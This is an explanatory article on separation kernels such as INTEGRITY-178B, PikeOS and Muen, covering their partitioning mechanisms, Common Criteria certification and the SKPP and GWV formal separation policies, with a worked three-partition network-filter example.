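# Separation kernels, their security certification, and what it offers for systems that run AI

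## What a separation kernel is and how security certification works

A separation kernel is a small operating system core that divides one computer into partitions and lets them communicate only as its configuration allows. A partition is a container of memory, processor time, devices and programs. Builders of aircraft, military systems and medical devices use these kernels where programs that are not equally trusted have to share a processor. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues counted more than twenty implementations in *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017).

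Developers of separation kernels support their security claims with different kinds of evidence. Green Hills Software of California put its kernel, INTEGRITY-178B, through a US government evaluation that ended in 2008. The German firm SYSGO obtained a German certificate for PikeOS in 2022. The Swiss firm codelabs publishes the source code of its kernel, Muen, together with machine-checked proofs about it. Anyone who wants to run AI models, or the code those models write, on such a kernel needs to know what each kind of evidence covers.

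### The problem of the shared machine

Programs that need protection from one another often have to run on one computer. For example, one program may hold secret keys while another reads messages from an open network, and a flaw in the second should not expose the keys. Running them on separate computers would solve this problem but add hardware, weight and power consumption. On a shared computer, the separation depends on software, and somebody has to show that this software works.

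Around 1980, the favoured plan was to put all security-critical code in one "security kernel", have it enforce a single policy over the whole system, and prove it correct. John Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) uses a print spooler to explain why this plan kept failing. Under the military policy of the day, a program could not write to anything below its classification. A spooler has to run at the highest classification to read everybody's print files. It then cannot delete a lower-classified file after printing it, because deletion counts as writing. Designers therefore exempted the spooler from the policy and called it a trusted process.

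Every such exemption adds to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. Rushby complained that nobody could state what a proof about the kernel and the exempted programs together should establish. He pointed to the ACCAT Guard, a device for exchanging messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Its designers built it on a kernel that let information flow only towards the higher classification, though half of the device's job was to pass approved messages down. They therefore needed trusted processes to bypass the kernel's restriction, and verifying those processes took far more effort than they had planned.

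### Rushby's proposal

Rushby started instead from a system in which every component has its own box and the boxes communicate over a few dedicated wires. His example is an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network. A "red" component receives readable data from the computer, a cryptographic unit encrypts it, and a "black" component sends the result to the network. Black also needs the packet headers in readable form, so a second wire, the bypass, runs between red and black. A small program there, the censor, checks that the traffic looks like legitimate headers. The red software is too large to verify, but red can reach the network only through the cryptographic unit or the censor, so the censor is the only software in the design with a security-critical task. Rushby thought a fairly simple censor could cut illicit traffic over the bypass to an acceptable rate, though he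 did not expect it to stop all of it.

The separation kernel recreates those boxes and wires on one processor. Rushby's criterion was that no component should be able to distinguish the shared machine from a physically distributed one. He called the simulated machines "regimes", though the usual word is now "partitions". The kernel contains no rules about secrets or classifications, and the censor needs no special privilege. An analyst can therefore verify the kernel without knowing which programs it will host, and can verify the censor as though it ran alone in its own box.

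The analyst has to show that the kernel allows no channels beyond the permitted ones. Rushby made this easier by cutting the permitted channels and checking whether any others remain. Two regimes that communicate through software must share some object X, which one writes and the other reads. Suppose the analyst replaces X with X1 wherever the sender refers to it, and with X2 wherever the receiver does. This cuts the channel through X, so if the two regimes are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. Rushby conceded that a proof about an altered system might look specious as evidence about the real one, but he answered that the alteration only renames objects, so an analyst can understand its consequences completely.

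Rushby also had a working example, the Secure User Environment, which a British defence laboratory had built for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, and its designers kept it that small by imposing severe restrictions. Each regime had a fixed area of memory. The designers banned direct memory access because a device that uses it reads and writes memory without passing through the processor's protection. Each regime also kept the processor until it yielded, so one that never yielded could stall all the rest. Rushby classed this as a reliability problem, not a security problem. Current designs do more to prevent such stalls. Muen, developed by codelabs, gives programs fixed turns on the processor. It also uses Intel hardware to confine devices instead of forbidding them direct access.

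A correct separation kernel ensures that the red component can reach the network only through the cryptographic unit or the censor. It is not designed to ensure that the censor blocks everything it should.

### Ordinary operating systems and hypervisors

A general-purpose operating system such as Linux provides files, device drivers, user accounts and networking, and much of the code behind these services has control over every program on the machine. A separation kernel leaves such services out or moves them into partitions. NIAP, the US evaluation body, reports in its *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) that INTEGRITY-178B has no file system, shell prompt or user logins. The kernels whose size Zhao and colleagues could establish each had fewer than ten thousand lines of code. An ordinary hypervisor is more like a separation kernel than Linux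 is, since it also gives each guest a virtual machine. In Rushby's 1981 comparison, the hypervisor of his day gave each guest an exact copy of the underlying hardware, whereas a separation kernel may offer something simpler but must supply communication channels between some of its guests. Operators of a modern hypervisor also create, move and resize guests while it runs, but a separation kernel usually takes its partitions from configuration data fixed before start-up. The two kinds of system have become harder to tell apart since 1981. Zhao and colleagues describe the embedded hypervisor as the mainstream form of separation kernel, and Muen relies on Intel's virtualisation hardware and can host Linux.

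### MILS

Designers of high-security systems have turned Rushby's idea into an architecture called MILS, for multiple independent levels of security. The separation kernel is the lowest layer. The partitions above it may each hold data of a different classification, and small trusted components like Rushby's censor control what passes between them.

Zhao and colleagues list four properties that the kernel must provide. Data separation means that a program cannot alter another partition's programs or private data, or control its devices. Information flow security restricts communication to authorised channels between identified partitions. Temporal separation lets partitions take turns using the same resource, provided the system clears it between turns and no partition can disturb the service that another receives. Damage limitation keeps a failure inside the partition where it began, and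 Zhao and colleagues treat it as a consequence of the other three. The aviation industry was the first to use such kernels, in the 1990s, when it moved to shared onboard computers. Its main concern was safety, so it focused more on malfunctioning programs than on spying.

A MILS system depends heavily on its integrator, the person or firm that writes the configuration data and combines the kernel with hardware, drivers and applications. For INTEGRITY-178B, the configuration file defines the partitions, each partition's memory and other resources, the schedule, and the flows that the kernel will allow between subjects (active programs to which the kernel grants or denies access). If the integrator permits a flow by mistake, a correct kernel will still allow it.

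### The Common Criteria

Few buyers can check a claim of separation themselves. The Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, give governments and firms a shared method for third-party evaluation. Government bodies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 edition. In May 2026, a new edition of the first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 text. The changes were mostly revised terminology and corrections. The evaluations of INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS predate both editions.

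An evaluation may begin from a protection profile, which sets security requirements for a whole class of products. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains that consumer groups and technical communities can use the standard's constructs to express their needs in this way. The US government issued the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP) in June 2007. A security target covers a single product. The developer normally writes it, identifying the exact version and configuration under evaluation, the threats the product should counter, the assumptions about its surroundings, and the evidence offered. Green Hills wrote its security target to conform to the SKPP, while SYSGO wrote one for PikeOS without using a protection profile.

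A laboratory then does most of the examining. In the US scheme, the laboratory is a commercial firm that the developer hires and pays. The evaluators study the developer's documents, run tests, search for vulnerabilities and write an evaluation technical report. At higher levels they also study the source code. A government body runs the scheme, monitors the laboratories and confirms or rejects their findings, which is an important safeguard because developers pay the laboratories. In the United States that body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), through which the National Security Agency (NSA) and the standards institute NIST run the scheme together. The laboratory SAIC evaluated INTEGRITY-178B, and the NSA also ran its own penetration tests. In Germany the body is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The laboratory atsec evaluated PikeOS, and BSI issued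 the certificate, *PikeOS Separation Kernel, Version 5.1.3* (2022). BSI now also certifies products under a European Union scheme, the EUCC. A recent example is BSI's *L4Re Secure Separation Kernel, Version CC 1.0.2* (2026).

It is easy to read too much into a certificate. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) cautions in its introduction that an evaluation is meaningful only in relation to the security properties evaluated and the methods used, and that poor choices of either can produce meaningless results. It advises purchasers to check whether the evaluated product suits their situation. The standard does not cover the decision to put a whole system into operation.

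### Assurance levels and component names

The standard groups its evidence requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. At a higher level, the developer has supplied more rigorous evidence about the product's security functions, but the product does not necessarily have more of them. From EAL4 upwards, the evaluators also assume an increasingly capable attacker. Semiformal evidence uses a notation with a restricted syntax and a defined meaning. Formal evidence uses a notation based on mathematics, in which an analyst can write proofs. The following summary draws on Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022).

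| Level | Official name | Design evidence from the developer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic specification of the interfaces | Basic; evaluators look for known weaknesses in public sources only |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Adds a basic design | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Architectural design | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design; source code | Enhanced-basic |
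| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semiformal interface specification and modular design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal interface specification and formal high-level design | High |

Even EAL7 requires formal evidence only down to the high-level design. The developer must map the source code to the design, but does not have to prove anything about the code mathematically. By contrast, codelabs' proof for Muen is about the source code, and it shows only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflow. A proof of that kind therefore has no equivalent EAL.

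A plus sign after a level means that the developer has added stricter components, but the label doesn't list them. For PikeOS, BSI lists five additions to EAL5, including AVA_VAN.5. AVA is the vulnerability assessment class, VAN is the vulnerability analysis family within it, and 5 is the family's most demanding component. The evaluators must search methodically for weaknesses and establish that the product resists an attacker with high attack potential. Attack potential is a measure of effort that includes the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, and the window of opportunity. Plain EAL5 requires only AVA_VAN.4, which covers attackers with moderate attack potential, so PikeOS met the EAL6 requirement for vulnerability analysis. BSI's list does not include ADV_SPM.1, the formal policy model that EAL6 also requires.

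NIAP found that INTEGRITY-178B met "High Robustness", the US government's top combined grade for the strength of a protection mechanism and the confidence in it. It also found that the product technically satisfied no EAL, though Green Hills advertises it as EAL6+.

On Muen's project page, codelabs names neither a Common Criteria certificate nor a national approval, and describes the kernel's verification as ongoing. Two students in Rapperswil wrote Muen in SPARK, a programming language for provable software. AdaCore's *Muen Separation Kernel Written in SPARK* presents it as the intended replacement for a commercial kernel in a workstation by secunet, a supplier to the German government and military. According to a paper of the German Bundestag, German products that handle classified information need an approval (*Zulassung*) from BSI. In *SINA Communicator H*, secunet states that its SINA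 H line has approval up to the German grade SECRET, but that approval is for secunet's products and is not evidence that BSI has assessed Muen itself.

| | INTEGRITY-178B | PikeOS | Muen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Green Hills Software, United States | SYSGO, Germany | codelabs, Switzerland |
| Hardware | PowerPC 750CXe on one Compact PCI card (evaluated version) | 64-bit x86, ARMv8 or PowerPC (evaluated version) | Intel x86/64; ARM64 builds also exist |
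| Source code | Closed | Closed | Open, under the GPLv3 |
| Kind of proof | Formal model of the security policy, as part of the evaluation | Formal models from research; no formal-model component in the certificate | Machine-checked proof of absence of run-time errors |
| Certificate | High Robustness under the SKPP; validation report of 1 September 2008 | EAL5+, 20 September 2022, valid until 19 September 2027 | None named by codelabs |

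## How the kernels keep programs apart

In all three kernels, the processor enforces most of the separation. It has at least two privilege modes, and a program in the lower mode cannot change the tables that control which memory it may use. The kernel runs in the higher mode. It selects each partition's tables before that partition's turn begins, and it regains control when the turn ends or when a program tries something the processor does not permit. In between, the kernel does not run, and the processor checks every memory access.

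Muen's design is the easiest to follow because *Muen Separation Kernel* (Rueegsegger and Buerki, 2024) documents it in detail. A Muen subject may be a small "native" program written for the kernel or a virtual machine that runs an operating system such as Linux.

### From policy to system image

A Muen system starts as a policy, a set of XML files in which the integrator lists the machine's hardware, the subjects, each subject's memory and devices, the channels between subjects, and the schedule. While the system runs, subjects cannot reach anything that the policy does not assign. In Muen's instructions for hosting a website, the policy even includes the web server's IP address, so the integrator has to build a new system image to change it.

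A component's programmer does not need to know the whole policy. Rueegsegger and Buerki (2024) explain in *Muen Component Specification* that each component comes with a list of the resources it needs, such as one channel for requests and another for responses. The list uses the component's own names for these resources, and the integrator maps each name to a real resource in the policy. A checking tool rejects the system if any name lacks a mapping.

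Muen's toolchain then turns the policy into tables. Some are used by the hardware, such as the page tables that define each subject's memory. Others become source code that is compiled into the kernel, such as the list of which subject receives which interrupt. At run time the kernel only looks up entries in the compiled tables. It cannot reach the subjects' page tables through its own address space, so a stray write by the kernel could not alter them.

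Before building the image, the toolchain also checks the policy for dangerous settings, such as those that would let a subject reach sensitive system memory, let it run on more than one processor core, or disable the timer that ends its turn. A packing tool then combines everything into one file. Genode's *Getting started with 'base-hw' on the Muen SK*, a guide to running the Genode operating system on Muen, shows the packer stopping with an error because a program named in the policy does not exist yet.

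The project has added a program called Tau0 as a second layer of checking. According to Muen's *τ₀*, Tau0 composes the image from a stream of small commands, such as creating a page table or assigning a device. It executes a command only if the result would still satisfy a list of invariants. For example, no two subjects may own the same page table, and a page of memory may appear in a subject's address space only if it belongs to a memory region or device assigned to that subject. The developers intend Tau0 to reconfigure running systems eventually, but so far it works only while the integrator is building the image.

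These tools can find contradictions and forbidden overlaps, but not a channel that the integrator should not have permitted. Tau0 also does not verify the hardware description, so an error there undermines every later check.

### Start-up

A boot loader places the image in memory and jumps to the kernel. The kernel checks for the processor features it needs, including virtualisation support and a time counter that runs at a constant rate. If one is missing, the kernel records a start-up failure. Otherwise it enables the hardware restrictions on devices, wakes the remaining cores, and waits until all have reached the same point. If the policy includes an Intel microcode update, each core installs it.

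Each core then enters VMX root mode, the more privileged of the two modes that Intel's virtualisation hardware provides. Subjects run in the other mode, non-root. For each of its subjects, the core prepares a control structure that holds the subject's state and specifies which actions must return control to the kernel. Finally, the core starts its timer and enters the first subject. The device restrictions are already active by then, so a driver never uses an unrestricted device.

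Rueegsegger and Buerki acknowledge that the kernel cannot recognise or report errors in the machine's initialisation before the kernel starts. An attacker who controls the boot loader could also load a different kernel altogether. A small initialisation program can provide a more limited check for individual subjects. It hashes each of a subject's memory regions, compares each hash with a reference value in the image, and starts the subject only if they match. This detects corrupted memory, but not the replacement of the whole image, including its reference values.

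### Memory and registers

Programs use virtual addresses. The processor translates each one into a physical location using page tables, and if the tables contain no entry for an address, the access fails. Muen's toolchain makes a separate set of page tables for every subject. When it is a subject's turn to run, the kernel points the processor to that subject's set.

A subject that runs Linux needs a second set of page tables, because Linux uses its own set to separate its processes. Muen provides the second set through nested paging. The processor first translates an address through the tables that Linux controls, to get the address that Linux treats as physical. It then translates that address through the second set, which Linux cannot access. An attacker with complete control of Linux can rewrite the first set, but the second still confines the attacker to the memory that the policy assigns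 to the subject.

A wrong entry in a page table could let one subject read or change another's memory. The kernel would not detect this, because the processor would treat the access as legitimate. This is why the toolchain checks the tables so thoroughly beforehand.

Registers need separate treatment because all subjects on a core use the same ones. At each switch, the kernel saves the outgoing subject's registers to memory and loads the complete state of the next subject. Otherwise, the next subject could read leftover values, which might include part of a secret key. Muen also swaps the floating-point registers at every switch, whereas some operating systems have left them in place until another program needs them.

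Two further tables, called bitmaps, specify which special registers and which device ports a subject may use. Integrators have to be careful with the special registers because some affect the whole machine and the kernel does not keep a separate copy for each subject. Caches are also shared, and a program may be able to learn something about the program that ran before it from how quickly they respond.

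### Devices

Page tables do not limit which memory a device can reach through direct memory access (DMA). Without another safeguard, a faulty driver could make its network card overwrite any part of memory, including the kernel. The designers of the Secure User Environment banned DMA.

Muen relies on Intel's VT-d hardware to restrict which memory devices can access. VT-d includes an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses that devices use, much as page tables do for programs. Each request includes the device's identity, and the IOMMU looks up the address in the tables that the toolchain made for that device. The kernel installs these tables at start-up. If the IOMMU were missing or had the wrong tables, every driver of a DMA-capable device would become part of the trusted computing base.

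Devices also send interrupts, signals that make the processor stop what it is doing. VT-d blocks any interrupt that the policy has not assigned to the device. When a permitted interrupt arrives, the processor leaves the current subject and enters the kernel, which looks up the subject that should receive the interrupt and sets a bit in that subject's list of pending interrupts. The kernel then resumes the subject that was running. The recipient gets the interrupt when its own turn comes, so a busy network card cannot bring its driver's turn forward. But each interrupt takes a little time from the running subject while the kernel records it.

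The drivers run as ordinary subjects in non-root mode. codelabs supplies disk drivers, along with Linux modules that provide network and storage interfaces over Muen's memory channels. A bug in a driver can disrupt the device and the programs that use it, but does not give the driver access to other subjects' memory.

### Processor time

Muen divides time on each core into repeating major frames, and divides each major frame into minor frames. A minor frame gives the core to one group of subjects for an exact length of time. At the start of a minor frame, the kernel loads a countdown timer in the processor. When the timer reaches zero, the processor returns control to the kernel, even if the subject is in an endless loop that could otherwise stall everything else on the core.

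On a multicore machine, major frames have the same length on every core, and the cores wait for one another before starting each new frame. Subjects never move between cores, so the kernel needs no code for moving them, and each core's kernel needs no access to the data of subjects on other cores. Muen never runs two hardware threads on one core, because they would share too much of the core's internal state.

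Subjects that do not need protection from one another's timing can share a minor frame. They run in rotation, and each may give up the rest of its time or sleep until an event wakes it. Muen has no priorities, because preventing high-priority subjects from starving the others would require complicated code. If every subject in the group is asleep, the core stays idle until the minor frame ends. The unused time does not go to another group, which keeps the schedule predictable but wastes processor time.

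The integrator can prepare several major frames for different workloads. One privileged subject chooses among them by writing a number to memory, and the kernel applies the choice when the current major frame ends.

### Communication

Subjects exchange data through channels, which are regions of memory that one subject may write and another may read. The two subjects' page tables enforce the direction, so the kernel needs no code for copying messages and never reads their contents. If a wrong page table entry let the reader write as well, it would create a channel in the opposite direction.

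A writer usually also needs to notify the reader that a message has arrived, and Muen provides events for this. The subject executes a special instruction with an event number, and the kernel looks up the number in the subject's event table. The entry specifies an action, such as sending an interrupt to the reader. A number without an entry has no effect. Since a subject can supply only a number, and the policy fixes what each number does, it can signal only the subjects that the policy connects it to.

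### Faults

When a subject attempts something its settings forbid, the processor stops it and passes control to the kernel, with a code for the reason. This is called a trap. The kernel handles a few kinds of trap itself, such as the end of a minor frame. For most others, it looks up the response in the subject's trap table, which also comes from the policy.

The kernel can respond to a trap by handing over to a monitor, a second subject with access to the registers of the subject that caused the trap. Linux on Muen depends on a monitor. For instance, Linux sometimes executes the CPUID instruction, which returns information about the processor's features and always causes a trap in non-root mode. The monitor then writes suitable values into Linux's registers and lets Linux continue.

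Another response to a trap is a system panic, which records the error and restarts the machine. The sample subject in *Muen Component Specification* uses this response by default. It makes sense for a small program proved free of run-time errors, because a trap there suggests that something is seriously wrong. It would be a bad choice for an untrusted program, since a single forbidden access would stop every other partition too.

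A controller subject can also restart a program that hangs. The program has to write a new timestamp at regular intervals, and if the timestamps stop, the controller can reset that program alone. The kernel has no comparable fallback. If a hardware error occurs while the kernel is running, it writes a crash record to memory that survives a restart, and the whole machine goes down.

### An example with three partitions

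The following invented configuration combines these mechanisms. An untrusted program running under Linux needs to send packets to a network. A filter must approve each packet, and a separate driver controls the network card. The Linux partition also contains a monitor. The 4 KB channel size and the event and interrupt numbers come from the sample component in *Muen Component Specification*.

| Memory region | Linux | Filter | Driver | Network card |
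|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux memory, 512 MB | read, write | none | none | none |
| Filter memory, 1 MB | none | read, write | none | none |
| Driver memory, 1 MB | none | none | read, write | none |
| "Outbox" channel, 4 KB | write | read | none | none |
| "Approved" channel, 4 KB | none | write | read | none |
| Packet buffer, 1 MB | none | none | read, write | read, write |

The toolchain turns the first three columns of permissions into page tables and the last into an IOMMU table. All three partitions share one core. The major frame lasts 10 ms, of which Linux gets the first 5 ms, the filter the next 2 ms and the driver the last 3 ms. A permitted packet travels as follows:

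1. At 2 ms, Linux writes the packet to the outbox and triggers event 16.
2. The processor enters the kernel, which finds event 16 in Linux's table and marks an event as pending for the filter. Linux resumes and keeps the core until 5 ms.
3. At 5 ms, the timer reaches zero. The kernel saves Linux's registers, loads the filter's, and delivers interrupt 64 to the filter.
4. The filter reads the packet, approves it, writes it to the second channel and triggers an event for the driver.
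5. At 7 ms, the driver's turn begins. It copies the packet to the packet buffer and tells the card to send it. The card fetches the packet by DMA, which the IOMMU permits because the buffer is in the card's table.

The packet waited 5 ms for the driver. The wait can be from 2 to 7 ms, depending on when Linux writes the packet, if the filter finishes within its turn. If the filter runs out of time, it continues at 15 ms and the driver gets the packet at 17 ms.

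The filter should copy the packet into its own memory before checking it. Otherwise Linux could change the contents after the check, if the filter's turn ended halfway through or if the integrator later moved Linux and the filter to different cores. The kernel would permit this because it lets Linux write to the outbox at any time.

Suppose an attacker has taken over Linux and wants to read the packet buffer. At 3 ms, he changes Linux's page tables to point to the buffer's physical address. The processor translates his address through those tables and looks up the result in the nested tables. Any entry there would lead only to memory that the policy had assigned to Linux. In this case the processor finds no entry, so it stops Linux and enters the kernel.

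The kernel records the reason for the trap and the address, then uses the trap table to transfer control to the monitor. Muen's Linux monitor halts when it has no rule for a trap. Linux cannot run again until the monitor resumes it, so the core stays idle until 5 ms. The filter then starts on time, as does the driver at 7 ms.

If the attacker took over the driver instead, he could send anything to the network, but the only data he would have from Linux would be packets that the filter had already approved. If he programmed the network card to read the filter's memory, the IOMMU would block the request because it has no entry for that memory. As in Rushby's encryption device, the filter is the only one of the three programs whose mistakes could let Linux's secrets out through the permitted channels.

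### What PikeOS does differently

In PikeOS, two layers do the work that Muen divides between its kernel and toolchain. BSI (2022) describes the lower layer as a microkernel that runs with the highest privileges and manages memory, processor time and threads. The upper layer, the PikeOS system software, runs in user space, sets up the partitions and handles communication between them. After start-up, it acts as a server that applications call.

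This arrangement keeps a lot of code out of the processor's privileged mode. But the system software is still part of the trusted computing base, and BSI compares it to a partition that holds every privilege. In the three-partition example, Linux would send its packet through a communication port provided by PikeOS, which would check each partition's configured access rights. A flaw in the system software could therefore connect partitions that should be isolated. This dependence is accepted in SYSGO's definition of isolation, under which an isolated partition communicates with no other partitions except those that host the system's programming interface.

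The integrator uses the Virtual Machine Initialization Table to assign each partition its memory, input and output resources, processes, file services, ports and "abilities". An ability is permission to call a particular privileged service. All partitions have the same two basic abilities. Ordinary partitions have only those two, and a partition with any others counts as a system partition. Inside a partition, the first task starts with all of the partition's abilities and can create further tasks with the same abilities or fewer. The untrusted program in the example would belong in an ordinary partition. Even if it took over every task there, it would gain no ability that the partition lacked.

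PikeOS allocates processor time in windows, which serve the same purpose as Muen's minor frames. It supports a wider range of hardware than Muen, so its hardware requirements are more general. The processor must have two privilege modes and a memory management unit. If ordinary programs can use a device capable of DMA, the hardware must include an IOMMU or have DMA switched off.

PikeOS also allows drivers inside the kernel. If the integrator installed the network driver there, an attacker who took it over would no longer be confined to one partition. BSI's certificate does not cover kernel-level drivers or the code that adapts PikeOS to a particular board. The integrator has to approve all privileged programs and takes responsibility for them.

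### What INTEGRITY-178B does differently

INTEGRITY-178B organises everything that programs can use into objects, such as areas of memory, connections and clocks. According to NIAP, to communicate with another partition, a program calls a function for the relevant type of object and passes the kernel a reference to the object. The kernel then carries out the operation. A packet that Linux sent over a connection would pass through kernel code, whereas in Muen the two subjects share the memory and the kernel only passes on the signal.

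The rules in the kernel's static configuration file apply to individual subjects and resources. A subject is a set of tasks inside a partition. For example, an integrator could put two subjects in the untrusted partition and let only one of them use the connection to the filter. The schedule in the file covers tasks as well as partitions.

The evaluated product contains no device drivers. To use a network card, the integrator maps the card's control and data registers into one partition's memory and runs the driver there. Green Hills also allows restricted drivers that run partly in privileged mode, but the evaluated configuration had none. NIAP's description of the architecture does not mention an IOMMU. An integrator who gave a partition control of a DMA-capable card would therefore need some other way to stop the card from reading or writing the rest of memory.

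## The separation policy as mathematics, and the formal models of INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS

To prove that a kernel separates its partitions, an analyst needs an exact rule for which flows the kernel should permit and an exact definition of one program's influence on another. The SKPP contains such a rule. Three researchers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the US Department of Defense published a definition of influence in 2003, and Rockwell Collins later applied a revised version to INTEGRITY-178B.

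### The SKPP's two sets of rules

The SKPP describes a flow by a subject *s*, a resource *r* and a mode *m*. Information passes from the resource to the subject in read mode and from the subject to the resource in write mode. Each subject and resource belongs to exactly one partition, so a flow between *s* and *r* is also a flow between their partitions, *s.p* and *r.p*.

The integrator writes two sets of rules into the configuration data. The partition-to-partition (P2P) rules cover whole partitions, and the subject-to-resource (S2R) rules cover individual subjects and resources. For example, P2P might let the driver partition read from the filter partition, while S2R allows only the driver to do so, and not a logging program in the same partition.

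A small team from the Naval Postgraduate School and the MITRE Corporation wrote the profile for the NSA. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) explains why the team wanted both sets of rules. However complicated the S2R rules become, the official who approves a system can look at the P2P rules and know that the kernel will permit nothing beyond them. The profile's requirements on covert channels also depend on the P2P rules. A covert channel is a way for two programs to communicate through a shared resource that isn't meant to carry messages.

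For this to work, the kernel has to enforce both sets. The team's draft of July 2004 required exactly that:

```
ALLOWED(s, r, m)  =  (s, r, m) ∈ S2R
                     ∧ (s.p, r.p, m) ∈ P2P
```

The symbol ∈ means "is in" and ∧ means "and". The rule stood for two years. Then some vendors asked to enforce only one of the two sets, and in August 2006 the team let the configuration switch either policy off. A month later, the NSA told the team to give each entry one of three values: allow, deny, or null for "don't care". It also wanted S2R to take precedence, so that the kernel would consult P2P only where the S2R entry was null. The team saw no reason why the more detailed rules should win, and thought that a protection profile should not dictate the order of a product's checks. The published rule is a compromise:

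```
Let S = the S2R entry for s, r and m,
and P = the P2P entry for their partitions and m.

ALLOWED(s, r, m)  =
    ( S2R is on  →  S = allow ∨ (S = null ∧ P = allow) )
  ∧ ( P2P is on  →  P = allow )
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "if ... then". An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so switching a policy off removes its requirement.

The difference matters when P2P and S2R conflict. In the earlier example with Linux, a filter and a network driver, P2P should deny writes from the Linux partition to the driver partition, because every packet has to go through the filter. Suppose the integrator adds an S2R entry while debugging the network card, so that a diagnostic program in the Linux partition can write to the driver's packet buffer, and forgets to remove it. Under the 2004 rule, the kernel blocks the write because the flow is in S2R but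 not in P2P. Under the published rule with both policies active, the kernel also blocks it, because the second half of the formula is false. With only S2R active, the second half is automatically true, and the first half is true because the entry is "allow". The kernel therefore permits the write, and the diagnostic program can send packets that bypass the filter.

| S2R entry | P2P entry | 2004 rule | Published rule, both active | Published rule, only S2R active | Published rule, only P2P active |
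|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow | allow | permit | permit | permit | permit |
| allow | deny | refuse | refuse | permit | refuse |
| null (no entry in 2004) | allow | refuse | permit | permit | permit |
| deny | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse | permit |

Even with both policies active, the published rule is looser than the 2004 rule, because a null entry in S2R now leaves the decision to P2P. The 2004 rule never permits a flow that the published rule would refuse, so Levin and colleagues consider the 2004 rule a sound default for vendors. Levin, Irvine and colleagues had already said they preferred it in *Analysis of Three Multilevel Security Architectures* in 2007. The late change also left inconsistencies in the SKPP. For example, its rationale for covert channel analysis still assumes that the kernel enforces both policies equally.

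A kernel can check both sets during initialisation and store the results in hardware, so that the processor enforces them without further software checks at each access. But Levin and colleagues insist that trusted code must do the initial check. If an ordinary script merged the two sets into one table of permitted flows, nobody would have assurance that the table was right. The correctness of Muen's toolchain matters for the same reason.

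### Finding the subjects that must be trusted

P2P may permit information to travel in a circle. If partition 1 can send to partition 2, partition 2 to partition 3, and partition 3 back to partition 1, the rules alone do not reveal which of these flows is the dangerous one. The SKPP therefore requires the integrator to identify a strict base policy for each configuration. Levin and colleagues call it the PIFP Acyclic Subset, or PAS (PIFP stands for partitioned information flow policy). It is a selection of the P2P flows that contains no circles. Any subject that can cause a flow outside the selection must be trusted:

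```
ALLOWED(s, r, m)  →  (s.p, r.p, m) ∈ PAS
                     ∨ s ∈ trusted_subjects
```

If the base policy consists of the flows from partition 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, then a subject in partition 3 that writes to partition 1 has to be trusted. Leaving out a different flow would also break the circle, but a different subject would then have to be trusted. The mathematics does not determine which flow to leave out, so the organisation has to choose based on which data it considers sensitive.

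The profile also allows several partitions to count as one "policy equivalence class", for example because they all hold SECRET data. Circular flows inside a class do not matter. If the integrator in the Linux example adds a channel for incoming packets, Linux and the filter can form one class because both hold confidential data. The base policy then lets information flow from the driver into this class but not back out. The filter causes the outgoing flow when it writes an approved packet to the driver's channel, so the filter must be trusted, but Linux need not be. If the channel instead belonged to the filter's partition and the driver read from it, the driver would cause the outgoing flow and would have to be trusted too.

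The profile requires assurance in such a subject to match the value of the data in every class the subject can access. The profile also describes the base policy as a partial order, which Levin and colleagues regard as a mistake. If a partial order contains the flows from A to B and from B to C, it must also contain the flow from A to C. But an integrator puts a filter at B to prevent a direct flow from A to C.

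### The theorem of Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet

The SKPP formulas specify which flows the kernel should permit, but they do not define a flow by what a running machine does. A kernel could refuse every forbidden request and still leak data through a variable its designers overlooked. *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy* (Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet, 2003) proposed a theorem that would rule out such leaks, usually called GWV after the authors' initials. The SKPP requires vendors to supply a formal model of the security policy without prescribing one, but Levin and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that the NSA "seems to have encouraged" GWV.

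The theorem treats the machine's memory as a collection of named segments. It uses the following terms, written here in ordinary notation similar to van der Meyden's instead of the original Lisp:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*, *y* | Two possible states of the whole machine |
| *val*(*a*, *x*) | The contents of segment *a* in state *x* |
| *cur*(*x*) | The partition that is running in state *x* |
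| *segs*(*p*) | The segments that belong to partition *p* |
| *dia*(*a*) | The segments that the policy allows to influence *a* directly ("direct interaction allowed") |
| *next*(*x*) | The state of the machine one step after *x* |

For every segment *a* and every pair of states *x* and *y*:

```
Let D = dia(a) ∩ segs(cur(x)).

If    cur(x) = cur(y)
and   val(a, x) = val(a, y)
and   val(b, x) = val(b, y)  for every b in D,

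then  val(a, next(x)) = val(a, next(y)).
```

*D* is the set of segments that belong to the running partition and may also influence *a*. If two states have the same running partition and the same contents in *a* and in every segment of *D*, then *a* must still have the same contents in both after one step. So the new contents of *a* can depend only on its old contents, on which partition is running, and on the segments in *D*.

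Suppose that Linux is running and *a* is the driver's private memory. Let *x* and *y* be identical except that Linux holds a different secret key in each. No segment of the Linux partition may influence the driver's memory, so *D* is empty and all the conditions hold. The driver's memory must then be the same in both cases after the step. If the kernel let Linux pass even one bit of the key to that memory, its contents would differ for some pair of keys. The theorem would then be false for that kernel, so the analyst does not need to guess how the leak might happen.

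When the filter is running and *a* is the channel for approved packets, *D* contains the filter's own memory and the channel from Linux. The approved channel may then depend on anything in those segments, including a key that the filter should have blocked.

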